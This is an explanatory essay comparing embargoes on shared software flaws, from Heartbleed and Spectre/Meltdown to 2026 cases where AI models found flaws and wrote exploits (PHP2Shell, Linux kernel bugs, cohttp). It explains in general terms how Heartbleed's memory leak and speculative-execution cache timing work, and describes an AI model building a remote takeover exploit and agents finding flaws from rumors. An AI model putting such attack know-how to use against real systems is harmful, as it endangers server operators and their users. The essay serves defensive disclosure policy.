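The two best-documented cases of rivals handling a shared flaw happened before AI systems could find flaws in bulk. In 2014, a few companies knew about Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, for some weeks before it became public. In 2017, some of the world's largest technology companies kept Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the processors of nearly every modern computer, secret for seven months. Both secrets came out days earlier than planned.

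### What was wrong in OpenSSL

When an encrypted connection is idle, either computer can check that the other is still there by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, and stating its length. The other computer sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send a single character, give its length as 64,000, and get back that character plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That might be a customer's password or the secret key that protects the server's traffic.

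eWeek's *Heartbleed Saga Continues* quotes OpenSSL as putting the limit at 64 kilobytes of memory. But an attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked without leaving a trace. Heartbleed closely resembles the invented flaw in the library's greeting, except that it let strangers read a server's memory rather than overwrite it.

Some companies were vulnerable without knowing that they used OpenSSL. The Australian security researcher Troy Hunt pointed out that a website running Microsoft's server software, which doesn't use OpenSSL, often had another machine in front of it to handle encryption, and that machine often used OpenSSL.

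### Two finders in a few weeks

Google has never said exactly when it found Heartbleed. Its logs show a patch on March 21, 2014, and people at the company said it found the bug no earlier than March 1, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*, which gives a timeline by the newspaper group Fairfax Media. Google then began patching its own servers. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many other companies' websites, patched on March 31.

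On April 1, Google told OpenSSL's maintainers about Heartbleed. It added that it had "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo", but Mark Cox of OpenSSL said he never got their names, and Google declined to give them to reporters. Akamai, a competitor of CloudFlare, patched on April 4 after a tip from someone in what it called the OpenSSL community. Facebook also knew early but would not say how.

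CloudFlare's source is also uncertain. On April 8, Kurt Seifried of the Linux distributor Red Hat wrote on an Openwall mailing list that CloudFlare credited Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing firm, and Finland's national cybersecurity center. Vincent Danen (2014), also of Red Hat, wrote on the same list that OpenSSL had not told CloudFlare. If the dates are right, CloudFlare patched its servers before Codenomicon found the flaw, so Codenomicon can't have been the source and Google is the most likely one.

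Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently around April 3, according to *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed* (bennyboy64, 2014), a summary of the Fairfax reporting on the technology site Slashdot. The firm knew by April 5 at the latest, because someone there registered the address heartbleed.com that day, a public record that Solar Designer (2014) pointed out in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*. Codenomicon reported the flaw to the Finnish center, which passed it to OpenSSL on April 7.

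OpenSSL and Red Hat had meanwhile planned to publish on April 9. Red Hat heard of the flaw late on April 6, US time, and a few hours later one of its employees in India emailed other Linux distributors. The email gave the planned date but almost no detail, and distributors had to reply to learn more. SuSE, Debian, FreeBSD and AltLinux replied and got the details. Ubuntu, Gentoo and Google's Chromium project also replied, but by then the employee had gone to bed. By the time he woke up, OpenSSL had received the Finnish report, and its maintainers published that day.

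Seifried was not sure of the reason, but suspected that OpenSSL's maintainers thought criminals had probably found the flaw too, since two groups had found it independently. Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco, Juniper, Ubuntu and Australia's national response team all learned of Heartbleed at the same time as the public. Some of Yahoo's services remained vulnerable for up to 48 hours, while anyone could read how the attack worked.

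### Did Google wait too long?

Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called Google's conduct over Heartbleed "quite unethical" because it told its friends before it told the people who could fix OpenSSL. Patrick Gray, who hosts a security podcast, thought it was perfectly reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first. He said the flaw had been there for two years and 11 more days made little difference to the public.

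Gray's point about the two years is weaker than it looks, since Codenomicon found the flaw about 13 days after Google wrote its patch. If Google had told OpenSSL on March 21, the maintainers and distributors would have had those 13 days to prepare instead of two. Google did need time, as Hunt said, because it may have had a million servers to update. But it could have protected its customers just as well by telling the maintainers and asking them not to publish until it had finished.

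OpenSSL's decision to publish two days early is harder to judge. Jussi Eronen of the Finnish center thought the maintainers should have kept the secret after the second report, because many websites could then have patched before the public knew. He also said vendors could at least have been warned that something major was coming on April 7. Gray objected to advance notice in general, saying that groups that receive it "always leak like sieves". An anonymous member of a large Linux distribution wanted at least three days' notice, and ideally seven.

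Eronen seems right about those two days. Both known finders had reported the flaw to people who would fix it, and nobody had firm evidence of attacks, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later published signs of one possible attack the previous November. Two days would have let Ubuntu and the other distributors prepare their updates. But OpenSSL's maintainers couldn't know how many others had found the flaw, and as a volunteer project they had few resources for finding out.

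Oddly, Heartbleed went unreported for two years and was then found twice within weeks. One Slashdot reader thought someone had talked. Another suggested that a bug in Apple's encryption code, made public in February 2014, had prompted security teams everywhere to look for similar mistakes. Neither had proof, but the second explanation matters for embargoes. If news of one flaw leads many people to search the same kind of code, a rediscovery rate averaged over several years will be much too low for the weeks that follow.

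### Rivals pay for maintenance

OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to TechRadar's *Tech giants spend big to avoid another Heartbleed*. Ben Laurie, a member of its core team who also worked at Google, said the project needed more people to audit the code and review changes, which required donated time or money.

On April 24, 17 days after Heartbleed became public, the Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for open-source projects that many companies rely on. Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) lists Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Dell among the founding backers, along with Google and Facebook, which had known of Heartbleed early, and Amazon Web Services and Cisco, which had not. Los Angeles Times' *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects*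 (2014) reported that a dozen companies had each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, and that the initiative had secured at least $3.9 million at the start. The money was for full-time staff, security audits, test equipment and travel.

The Core Infrastructure Initiative gave OpenSSL enough money to hire two full-time core developers, according to domain-b's *Open SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014). By the end of May, the initiative had gained five more backers, agreed to fund a security audit of OpenSSL, and appointed an advisory board that included the cryptographer Matt Green and the security writer Bruce Schneier (Linux Foundation, 2014).

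The sum was tiny for these companies, and any of them could have paid it years earlier. But each could free-ride on the others, like the banks North and South, until a crisis got them to pay together. The $4 million that Anthropic gave open-source security organizations in 2026 is about the same amount, but it came with thousands of reports for maintainers to deal with.

The initiative paid for finding and fixing flaws but did not settle whom to tell about the next flaw, which had been the main complaint of Ubuntu, Yahoo and the others.

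### How processors gave away secrets

A processor can work much faster than main memory can supply it with data. Instead of waiting, it guesses what a program will do next and starts that work early, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip.

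Suppose an attacker's program tries to read a secret byte, a number from 0 to 255, in memory it isn't allowed to read. It gets the processor to run ahead, read the byte, and fetch the item with that number from a list of 256 items. The processor then detects that the program has no permission and discards the results, but if the secret was 83, item 83 stays in the cache. The program times how long it takes to read each of the 256 items, and item 83 arrives much faster than the others, which reveals the secret. The program can then repeat the process for the next byte.

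Meltdown used this effect to break the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of an operating system. Hackett (2018), writing for Fortune the day after publication, described it as specific to Intel chips. Spectre tricked other programs into running ahead on the attacker's behalf. It was harder to exploit but affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Cloud companies were most at risk from both, because they run programs from many customers on the same machine.

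The chip companies had each adopted the same technique for speed, rather than copying a faulty component from one another. Researchers had discussed the technique's security problems as early as 1995, according to Art Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). He described a supply chain that was both horizontal and vertical, in which several chipmakers and the operating-system makers who built on their chips all had to prepare their own fixes. Some fixes went into microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, and others into operating systems. Fully solving most of the problems required new chips.

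### Seven months under embargo

On June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Google Project Zero and other researchers reported the Spectre and Meltdown flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm. Horn's team did not tell the rest of Google. The researchers had mentioned this to the chipmakers, who still assumed that Google knew, so Google's incident response team heard only in mid-July, 45 days later. Matt Linton of that team described this at a panel in August 2018, which TechTarget covered in *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018).

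Arm told some of its customers within ten days. According to *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019), Intel took charge of much of the coordination, and Microsoft and Apple learned of the flaws in August. Thomas Gleixner, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, summed up the message about Linux at that point as "Don't worry about Linux, we are taking care of that". He says Red Hat and SuSE were told in September, but Red Hat's Christopher Robinson said at the panel that his team officially heard at the end of November. Both may be right if a few Red Hat engineers knew before the company's security team did.

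Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in a talk that some kernel developers heard rumors of the flaw on October 25, and only because another large operating-system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them (Kerner, 2018, *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown, Spectre Response*). That same month, almost five months after the first report, Microsoft told the other companies that it could use the flaw to attack web browsers. Nobody had been preparing browser fixes until then.

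Part of the trouble was that Intel had been dealing with each vendor separately. In early November, the chipmakers, the researchers and a few other companies met in person, and Paul Turner of Google explained Retpoline, his defense against one form of Spectre, to Google's competitors. Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response, recalled thinking, "Who shares mitigations with competitors?" Linton said that until then "we were all afraid to talk to one another".

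Intel kept the Linux distributors SuSE, Red Hat and Canonical (the company behind Ubuntu) from talking to one another, and each came up with its own solution. Kroah-Hartman said Intel let them talk only in the last week of December, after kernel developers had "yelled" and pleaded. Intel had told the maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel about Spectre on December 21, less than three weeks before the planned publication. Gleixner recalls three sets of Spectre patches, "all broken", and arguments the developers could not settle because they lacked information.

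Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August. Google extended it first to January 3, 2018, and then to January 9, as AMD told Congress in a letter reported by Nellis (2018) in *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public*.

By late 2017 other people were finding the flaws. Months earlier, the researcher Anders Fogh had written a blog post about a possible attack of this kind. Daily Herald's *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown* reports that in late November Thomas Prescher, a former Intel engineer, discussed it with friends in Dresden, went home and had it working by 2 a.m. On December 3, a team at Graz University of Technology finished its own exploit and emailed Intel immediately. The team waited nine days for an answer, according to Changelog's *Keeping Spectre Secret*, which quotes The Verge. These finders joined the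 embargo.

The companies could not hide the repair. Linux developers discuss their code in public, and in October they posted patches that separated the kernel's memory map from those of ordinary programs. The change was unusual and slowed computers down, yet developers were pushing it through quickly. One observer wrote that it had "all the markings of a security patch", according to Willison (2018). In November, Microsoft added similar protection to a test version of Windows, where the researcher Alex Ionescu noticed it. Two competing operating systems were making the same change at the same time despite the slowdown, which strongly suggested that the problem lay in the hardware they both ran on.

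The Register, a British technology site, published a story about the flaw on January 2. The next day Google (2018) released the details six days early, citing public reports and growing speculation in the press.

### Fixes on the day

Google, Microsoft and Amazon could say soon afterward that they had largely protected their cloud customers, but smaller competitors couldn't. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, said that others had "a six-month head start" and that his company was scrambling. DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on January 19, and Rackspace had several teams working on one (Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* carries these accounts from the Wall Street Journal). Debian, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, was left out of the embargo, and Kroah-Hartman said Oracle was too.

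Even companies with months to prepare shipped bad updates. Manion listed Intel microcode that made computers unstable and Windows updates that stopped some AMD machines from starting. The first Meltdown updates for Windows 7 and Server 2008 let any user read the kernel's memory and take full control of the computer, which was worse than the flaw they were meant to fix. Manion blamed the difficulty of the problem as well as the lack of time, so the embargo was only partly responsible. But the vendors who worked separately didn't have others checking their patches.

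The updates also made computers slower. Because of these drawbacks, Manion advised operators of industrial and safety systems not to install them without significant testing, and said that ordinary users might gain little from them. Operators who learned of the flaws on January 3 had to decide whether to install the updates when news coverage was at its peak.

### Who knew before Washington

CERT/CC and officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the public announcement. No company had asked CERT/CC to help coordinate the response. Rob Joyce, the White House's top cybersecurity official, said the National Security Agency had not known about the flaws either. Homeland Security's response team at first pointed to advice that only replacing the processor would fully remove the flaws, but later told people to patch instead.

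But Intel had told customers in China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lenovo and Alibaba had known in advance, and Senator John Thune later named Huawei too. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of Intel's conversations with these companies, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called the idea that it had passed on information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a nondisclosure agreement covered what Intel had told it. Researchers found no evidence that anyone misused the information.

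Intel had an ordinary commercial reason to tell Lenovo and Alibaba. Lenovo builds computers with Intel chips and had to distribute the updates, and Alibaba runs China's largest cloud service. If the rule is to tell whoever can install a fix on the most machines, both should be told. Intel's choice was weak because it applied that rule to large customers abroad but left out smaller cloud companies and Linux distributions at home that also had fixes to install.

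### Congress asks for an explanation

On January 24, 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. CyberScoop reported that they argued no one company or sector "working in isolation" could protect its users. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reports that they asked who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had informed the government and CERT/CC, and why hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies had not been told.

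The companies all defended the embargo as standard practice, but they differed on whose job it was to tell the government:

- Intel (2018) wrote that it had told only companies that could help protect users. It had planned to brief governments before January 9, and the leak came first.
- Google left the decision to the chipmakers. It saw its role as finding flaws and reporting them, and did not analyze the risks of flaws in other companies' products (Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*).
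- AMD said it had accepted Google's deadlines and told nobody.
- Arm pointed out that it licenses designs to other companies, which make the chips, so it could only work with those customers on fixes.
- Microsoft had told several antivirus companies some weeks ahead, so that their products would keep working after the update.

So the finder left it to the chipmakers to tell the government, and they either put it off or did not see it as their job. Intel also argued that the flaws posed little risk to critical infrastructure, because industrial control systems rarely run untrusted software. That is a fair point about a power station's controllers, but it does not cover hospitals and utilities that keep records on ordinary servers or rent servers from a cloud company. Intel added that telling operators early would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. This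 is true of developing fixes, but operators also have to test and install them.

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on July 11, chairman Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018). He also said that Intel had declined to testify and should have been there. Senator Bill Nelson called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable".

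News reports conflict on whether Joyce Kim of Arm, the only industry witness, said that Arm had notified the government before publication. According to MeriTalk, she said it had, though after notifying its customers. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that she explained why Arm had not notified the government beforehand. Nextgov's version fits Thune's statement better.

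Manion's testimony was the most useful of the day because CERT/CC had no part in the embargo to defend. He called the process "reasonably successful", but thought the companies had gone too far in trying to prevent a leak. He knew of no leaks by the Homeland Security teams that handle such warnings, and of only a few by organizations CERT/CC had notified, across 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. He also mentioned a Microsoft program that gives qualified governments five days' notice of flaws. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days early, so even those governments could have first learned of them from the news.

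Six days after the hearing, Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote to CERT/CC about how to improve coordination. They warned that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can "significantly increase the risks", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). Thune told reporters he would prefer that the industry solve the problem without a law. There was some sign that it would, because when researchers found new variants of the flaws that year, several companies told the government more than a month before publication.

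### What changed for Linux

The kernel developers also changed how they handle chip flaws. For ordinary software flaws, they publish fixes as soon as possible, with an embargo of seven days or, in exceptional cases, 14. Those embargoes are too short for a chip flaw, where the fix may depend on months of work by the manufacturer. Intel's lawyers were used to nondisclosure agreements, but the kernel community is not a formal body that could sign one.

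Gleixner describes the substitute that the developers and the major companies agreed on. A small hardware security team receives the report, checks it and picks the developers needed. They work on an encrypted mailing list and pledge secrecy in a memorandum. Anyone who breaks the pledge is excluded from that case and all later ones, which Gleixner considers a highly effective deterrent. He had to write the mailing-list software himself because the existing programs proved abandoned or unreliable.

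As a result, coordination was better when Foreshadow, another processor flaw, became public in August 2018. Kroah-Hartman said Intel had told the kernel developers about it properly and in time. He also said Windows and Linux developers now had a back channel through which they fixed bugs for each other.

### The two cases side by side

| | Heartbleed | Spectre and Meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Days of secrecy | At least 17 from Google's patch, of which OpenSSL knew for 6 | 216 from the report to the chipmakers |
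| Who knew early | Google, CloudFlare, Akamai, Facebook, OpenSSL and Red Hat; Codenomicon and the Finnish center independently; four distributors for a few hours | Intel, AMD, Arm, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Lenovo, Alibaba and Huawei, later some Linux distributors; thousands of people in dozens of organizations |
| Who did not | Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco, Juniper, Ubuntu, Australia's response team | Homeland Security, the NSA, CERT/CC, Debian, Oracle, Joyent and other small cloud companies |
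| What ended it | A second finder's report, 2 days before the planned date | Public Linux patches and press reports, 6 days before the planned date |
| Fixes on publication | OpenSSL had a patch; most distributors and device makers had yet to ship it | Large clouds mostly protected; Meltdown patches for major systems; little for Spectre; several faulty updates |

Few organizations knew about Heartbleed before it was disclosed, and none is known to have leaked it to the public, which supports the case for telling only a small group. But the secrecy did not stop Codenomicon from finding the flaw, and it left most of the companies that needed the patch with no time to prepare. Once OpenSSL had a fix, giving the main distributors a few days' notice would have added little risk, because the planned publication was only about a week away.

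Spectre and Meltdown are evidence that a large group can keep a secret. Doerr found it "honestly shocking" that thousands of people had kept this one for so long. No one has shown that any of them went to the press. The secret came out because developers had to do part of the repair in public, and telling Debian or CERT/CC would not have made those patches any more visible. The group was unusual, though, because most of its members were huge companies whose own products were at risk, and a wider group might have been less careful. Keeping people out may have helped in the early months, when no fix existed. It is much harder to defend for December, when the patches were already public and the distributors still weren't allowed to share what they knew with each other.

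### If an AI model had found them

Project Zero reported Spectre and Meltdown to Intel six weeks before Google's own response team knew about them. With Heartbleed in 2014, Google patched its own systems before telling OpenSSL. A frontier lab could choose either course. Keeping its vulnerability researchers separate from its product teams would stop it from getting a head start on competitors, but its customers would have to wait for protection along with everyone else's. The 45-day gap at Google was partly an accident, and a lab could make such a gap much shorter by requiring its researchers to tell its product teams on the same day as other vendors.

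When a second team found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's maintainers had to guess how likely attackers were to find it too. An AI lab that finds a flaw could test this by running older or publicly available models on the same code and counting how often they find it. If a free model finds the flaw in one run out of five, criminals can probably find it too, and a long embargo makes little sense. If only the lab's strongest model finds it, and only once in a thousand runs, vendors may have more time. The test doesn't measure how easily human researchers like Prescher could find the flaw, and the lab would have to assume that attackers write good prompts. It would still have been better evidence than OpenSSL had on April 7, 2014.

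The Linux patches were public for over two months before the press worked out what they were for. Readers with the right expertise had to notice them, wonder why developers were hurrying, and guess at a flaw that few people had imagined. An AI model can read every change to the kernel on the day it appears and try to build an attack from it. In a similar case now, the companies would have to assume that the secret is at risk once they post the first patch, and do as much of the work as possible in private before then. The kernel's encrypted mailing lists make that possible, but the developers lose the public review that usually catches bad patches.

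AI would have helped less with some of the slowest work. The Heartbleed patch was simple, and most of the delay came from deciding whom to tell and reaching them. Mitigating Spectre required microcode updates, changes to several operating systems, and tests on many generations of chips, and a full repair meant designing new processors. Even if a model finds such a flaw overnight, manufacturers still need months to fix it, and other models can search the same chips during that time.

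In both cases the people involved could also drop their other work. Gleixner described the ten days after Spectre became public as a frenzy that left the kernel developers exhausted, and they were dealing with only one family of flaws. Maintainers who receive AI-found flaws by the dozen can't drop everything for each one, so they need to know early which are as serious as Heartbleed.

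## When a secret comes out before the fix

An embargo can end early in three ways. Someone who knows the secret reveals it, someone outside the group finds the same flaw, or developers fix the flaw in public and a reader works out what the fix is for. The Spectre embargo ended the third way, after Linux developers posted their patches. All three happened again in 2026, when a hint about a flaw was much more useful to an attacker than it had been in 2017.

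### A leak and a mistake

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate that about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use it, including those built on WordPress and Drupal. In 2026 researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, known together as PHP2Shell, that let anyone run programs on the server without a password. The timeline below combines accounts by the PHP Foundation and the security firm Wiz, both quoted in Willison (2026), with the first attack attempt reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

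| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19 | Wiz finds the first flaw, using AI models from Google and OpenAI |
| August 24 | Wiz reports the flaws to PHP's security team |
| September 21 | PHP acknowledges the report and starts on a fix |
| October 17 | First known attempt to use the flaws in an attack |
| October 20, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE numbers appear on public forums |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP publishes a warning and moves the release forward by a day |
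| October 20, about 20:00 | The security firm Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

The first leak was a Hacker News post that listed the two CVE numbers, cited a "reliable source", and claimed that an announcement was due on October 22. It gave the wrong release time and too high a severity score, and it had no technical details. But the security firm watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real, adding, "We were all supposed to wait until Thursday", as Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) describes. Any attacker who had doubted the anonymous post now had good reason to look for the flaws.

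Calif had also reported the flaws to PHP. The PHP Foundation attributes the firm's mistake to the leak and the early warning, which may have led someone at Calif to think the embargo was over. The video showed the exploit working against several targets and revealed a few more details. Calif deleted it, but copies spread. The Foundation thinks the video helped others write exploits, which were circulating more widely on October 21. The patches came out 23 hours after the CVE numbers appeared and 18 hours after the video.

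### Somebody else already knew

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the patches and three days before the leak on Hacker News, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attackers either found a flaw themselves or heard about it from someone inside the embargo, and the dates fit both explanations. Two firms had reported the flaws to PHP, which makes it more plausible that a third party could find them too.

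*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, since Wiz found the first flaw 59 days before the first known attack attempt. But the defenders had used up that head start by the time anyone could install a patch.

PHP took four weeks to acknowledge Wiz's report, nearly half the time between the report and the patches, and another 30 days to finish the fix. If PHP had replied within a week and then worked at the same speed, it would have released the patches around September 30, 17 days before the first known attempt. A shorter deadline might not have achieved this. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply from January, the finder would have published on September 23, two days after PHP started on the fix. Even with a 14-day extension, the details would have come out two weeks before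 the patches. Bringing in a coordinator after 15 days without an answer, as Anthropic now plans to do, might have helped more.

### Reports sent straight to a public list

In the same week, on October 20 and 21, the Zero Day Initiative sent six reports about flaws in Linux software to the maintainers and to public mailing lists (Mascellino, 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). The initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, reports flaws to vendors. Because these reports were also public, attackers could read about the flaws as soon as the maintainers could. Five of the flaws were in the Linux kernel, and two of those, in its built-in file-sharing server, had a severity score of 9.0.

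The Zero Day Initiative seems to have been following the kernel project's rule. Since May, the project has told finders in its documentation to treat bugs found by AI tools as already public and send them to the developers' open lists. Trend Micro credits its AI scanner with finding these flaws. This account comes from *Two CVSS 9.0 Linux KSMBD RCE Flaws Disclosed on Public Mailing Lists* (2026), on the security news site The Hacker News.

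Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux developer who criticized Intel over Spectre, was still unhappy. He replied to one report that it was on a public list without a patch, "so there's not much we can do with this". He replied to another, "Please fix your submission process."

The kernel's rule makes most sense when the finder attaches a fix. Without one, attackers can start work immediately, while users have to wait for the maintainers. On October 22 neither of the flaws scored 9.0 had a fix in the main version of the kernel. By October 24 a working exploit was public for another of the six, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The distributor AlmaLinux was testing fixed kernels by then but had not released them for general use. The security firm Sysdig knew of no attacks.

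The kernel project also assigns a CVE number only once a stable version has a fix. Operators who track flaws by CVE number therefore had nothing to look up while they were most exposed.

### When the repair gives the flaw away

The flaw with the public exploit was in code that an earlier repair had missed. Kernel developers had made that repair in the spring for a group of flaws called Dirty Frag. According to jefftk's blog post *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, a developer posted the fix publicly without explaining its importance, while the people who needed to act agreed to say nothing for a few days. Someone else noticed the change, realized what it was for and shared it publicly, so those involved considered the embargo over.

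On May 7 the researcher who had published it, known as _SiCk, explained on a mailing list how this had happened. jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, notes that other people had spotted the fix before _SiCk published. _SiCk called the flaw "Copy Fail 2", after another Linux flaw, Copy Fail, and for a short time Dirty Frag and Copy Fail 2 were easy to mistake for separate flaws. Such confusion can delay defenders who are rushing to patch.

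The clearest account of how quickly a public fix can attract attention concerns cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. Sapphire Livingstone reported a flaw in it on August 11. According to CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the fix appeared on a public site for review on August 14 and was released on August 20. For the first three days, the people who knew about the flaw included Livingstone, OCaml's security contacts and maintainers, and the members of the private chat channel through which the report arrived.

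Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, wrote that within about ten minutes of the fix becoming public, his website was receiving requests that tested for this kind of flaw. Willison (2026) quotes him as concluding that automated systems were monitoring public code. Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents only a rough idea of the flaw to see whether they could find it. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as writing that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available".

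The ten minutes are suggestive, but they come from one website. Automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites, so some of these requests might have arrived anyway, and requests that test for a flaw don't show that anyone broke in. Madhavapeddy's experiment with his own agents is better evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing who sent the requests.

Users of cohttp were exposed for much longer than the six days between the public fix and the release. The CVE record came out on August 29, nine days after the release, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the package as vulnerable in every version of the operating system after that date.

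### A fix that hadn't reached users

Anthropic reported a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and the kernel developers fixed it in all the stable versions they maintain. The flaw was still dangerous even though the fix was public. On October 27 Anthropic announced that its AI model had written an exploit that could take full control of some Linux servers over a network without a password. The exploit works against servers that use an optional feature allowing one connection to run over several network paths. Two days later, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) checked which distributors had shipped the fix.

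| Distribution | Status on October 29 |
|---|---|
| Debian, Oracle Linux, SUSE, Amazon Linux | Fixed packages for at least some kernels |
| Ubuntu 22.04 and later | High priority, fix in progress |
| Ubuntu 16.04 to 20.04 | Vulnerable, no fix |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 to 10 | Fix deferred |

The distributors disagreed about how urgent the flaw was. The kernel's team scored it 9.8, while Red Hat scored it 5.9 in one record and 8.1 in another. Neither the CVE record nor the fix mentions the optional feature that Anthropic's exploit relies on, so a distributor reading only those would have missed the main reason to hurry. Anthropic could have waited to announce the exploit until Ubuntu and Red Hat had shipped fixes. But attackers could already read the fix, and a deferred fix had no release date for Anthropic to wait for.

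### What to do after a break

The vendor that writes the fix usually has to decide when to publish, because it knows how close the fix is to ready. In its early warning, the PHP team reserved the right to release sooner if details became public or evidence of attacks appeared. Both conditions were arguably met that evening, since Calif's video revealed some details and Amazon had recorded an attack attempt. PHP still released at the time it had announced. That left operators exposed overnight, but it let them plan for a fixed hour and gave the team time to finish patches for four versions.

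Distributors and other vendors then have to decide what to tell their customers. Red Hat considers an embargo broken if information reaches the public before the agreed date, and it then discloses the flaw immediately so that customers know about the risk. This is sensible when the leak contains enough information for an attack. When only a CVE number has leaked, publishing everything would give attackers far more than the leak did, so it is safer to warn customers and hold back the details, as PHP did.

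People outside the embargo need a warning they can act on before the patch arrives. After the PHP leak, the EU's computer emergency response team (CERT-EU) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to prepare to patch immediately. CERT-EU added that those that couldn't should consider taking exposed applications off public networks. InfoQ reports that operators spent release day on basic questions, such as whether their systems used PHP, where to find the update and how to check that it had installed. Arghire writes that mass attacks began soon after the release and that many servers ran outdated versions. The patches covered only PHP 8.2 to 8.5, so operators with older versions would have had to upgrade PHP rather than apply a small update.

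A temporary workaround can protect a system until the patch is ready, but it may also break programs. For the Linux file-sharing flaws, Sysdig advised operators to turn off the file-sharing server where they didn't need it and otherwise to allow access only from trusted networks. For the flaw with the public exploit, Sysdig suggested restricting a kernel feature that some container software (tools that run programs in isolation from one another) needs. Operators who rely on that feature have to either break some programs or stay exposed. The Linux support company TuxCare had reproduced the exploit but hadn't confirmed that the restriction would stop it.

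Maintainers also need to publish in the right order. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells them to merge the fix into the project's code, release the new version, publish the advisory, submit it to a shared database and then announce it. Composer, the tool that PHP developers use to install packages, will then refuse to install the versions listed as vulnerable. In an open-source project, the fix can reveal the flaw as soon as it is public, so the new version should follow within minutes if possible. The new version of cohttp came six days after its fix became public.

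Some projects are reconsidering advance warnings. In May the developers of Wasmtime, software that runs programs in a protected environment, discussed keeping a permanent private list of organizations that need patches early. Fallin and Schneidereit (2026) agreed that such a list would tend to grow, and Schneidereit suggested rebuilding it from scratch periodically. This would help with long recipient lists, a problem OpenSSL's maintainers described.

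### Whether embargoes are still worth keeping

Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes lose much of their value when AI agents can turn public clues into exploits. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that his remedy is faster patching and releases. In the survival model, a rumor raises the chance of rediscovery as soon as it gets out, so a calculation that assumes a steady rediscovery rate is too optimistic.

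Madhavapeddy has shown this for one flaw. A commenter on Hacker News wondered how often an agent would find a flaw if the rumor were made up, and testing that would be a useful control. If agents often find something when given a false rumor, they are mostly finding easy flaws, and the rumor adds little. The PHP leak doesn't settle the question, because Calif's video came out before the new exploits began to spread widely.

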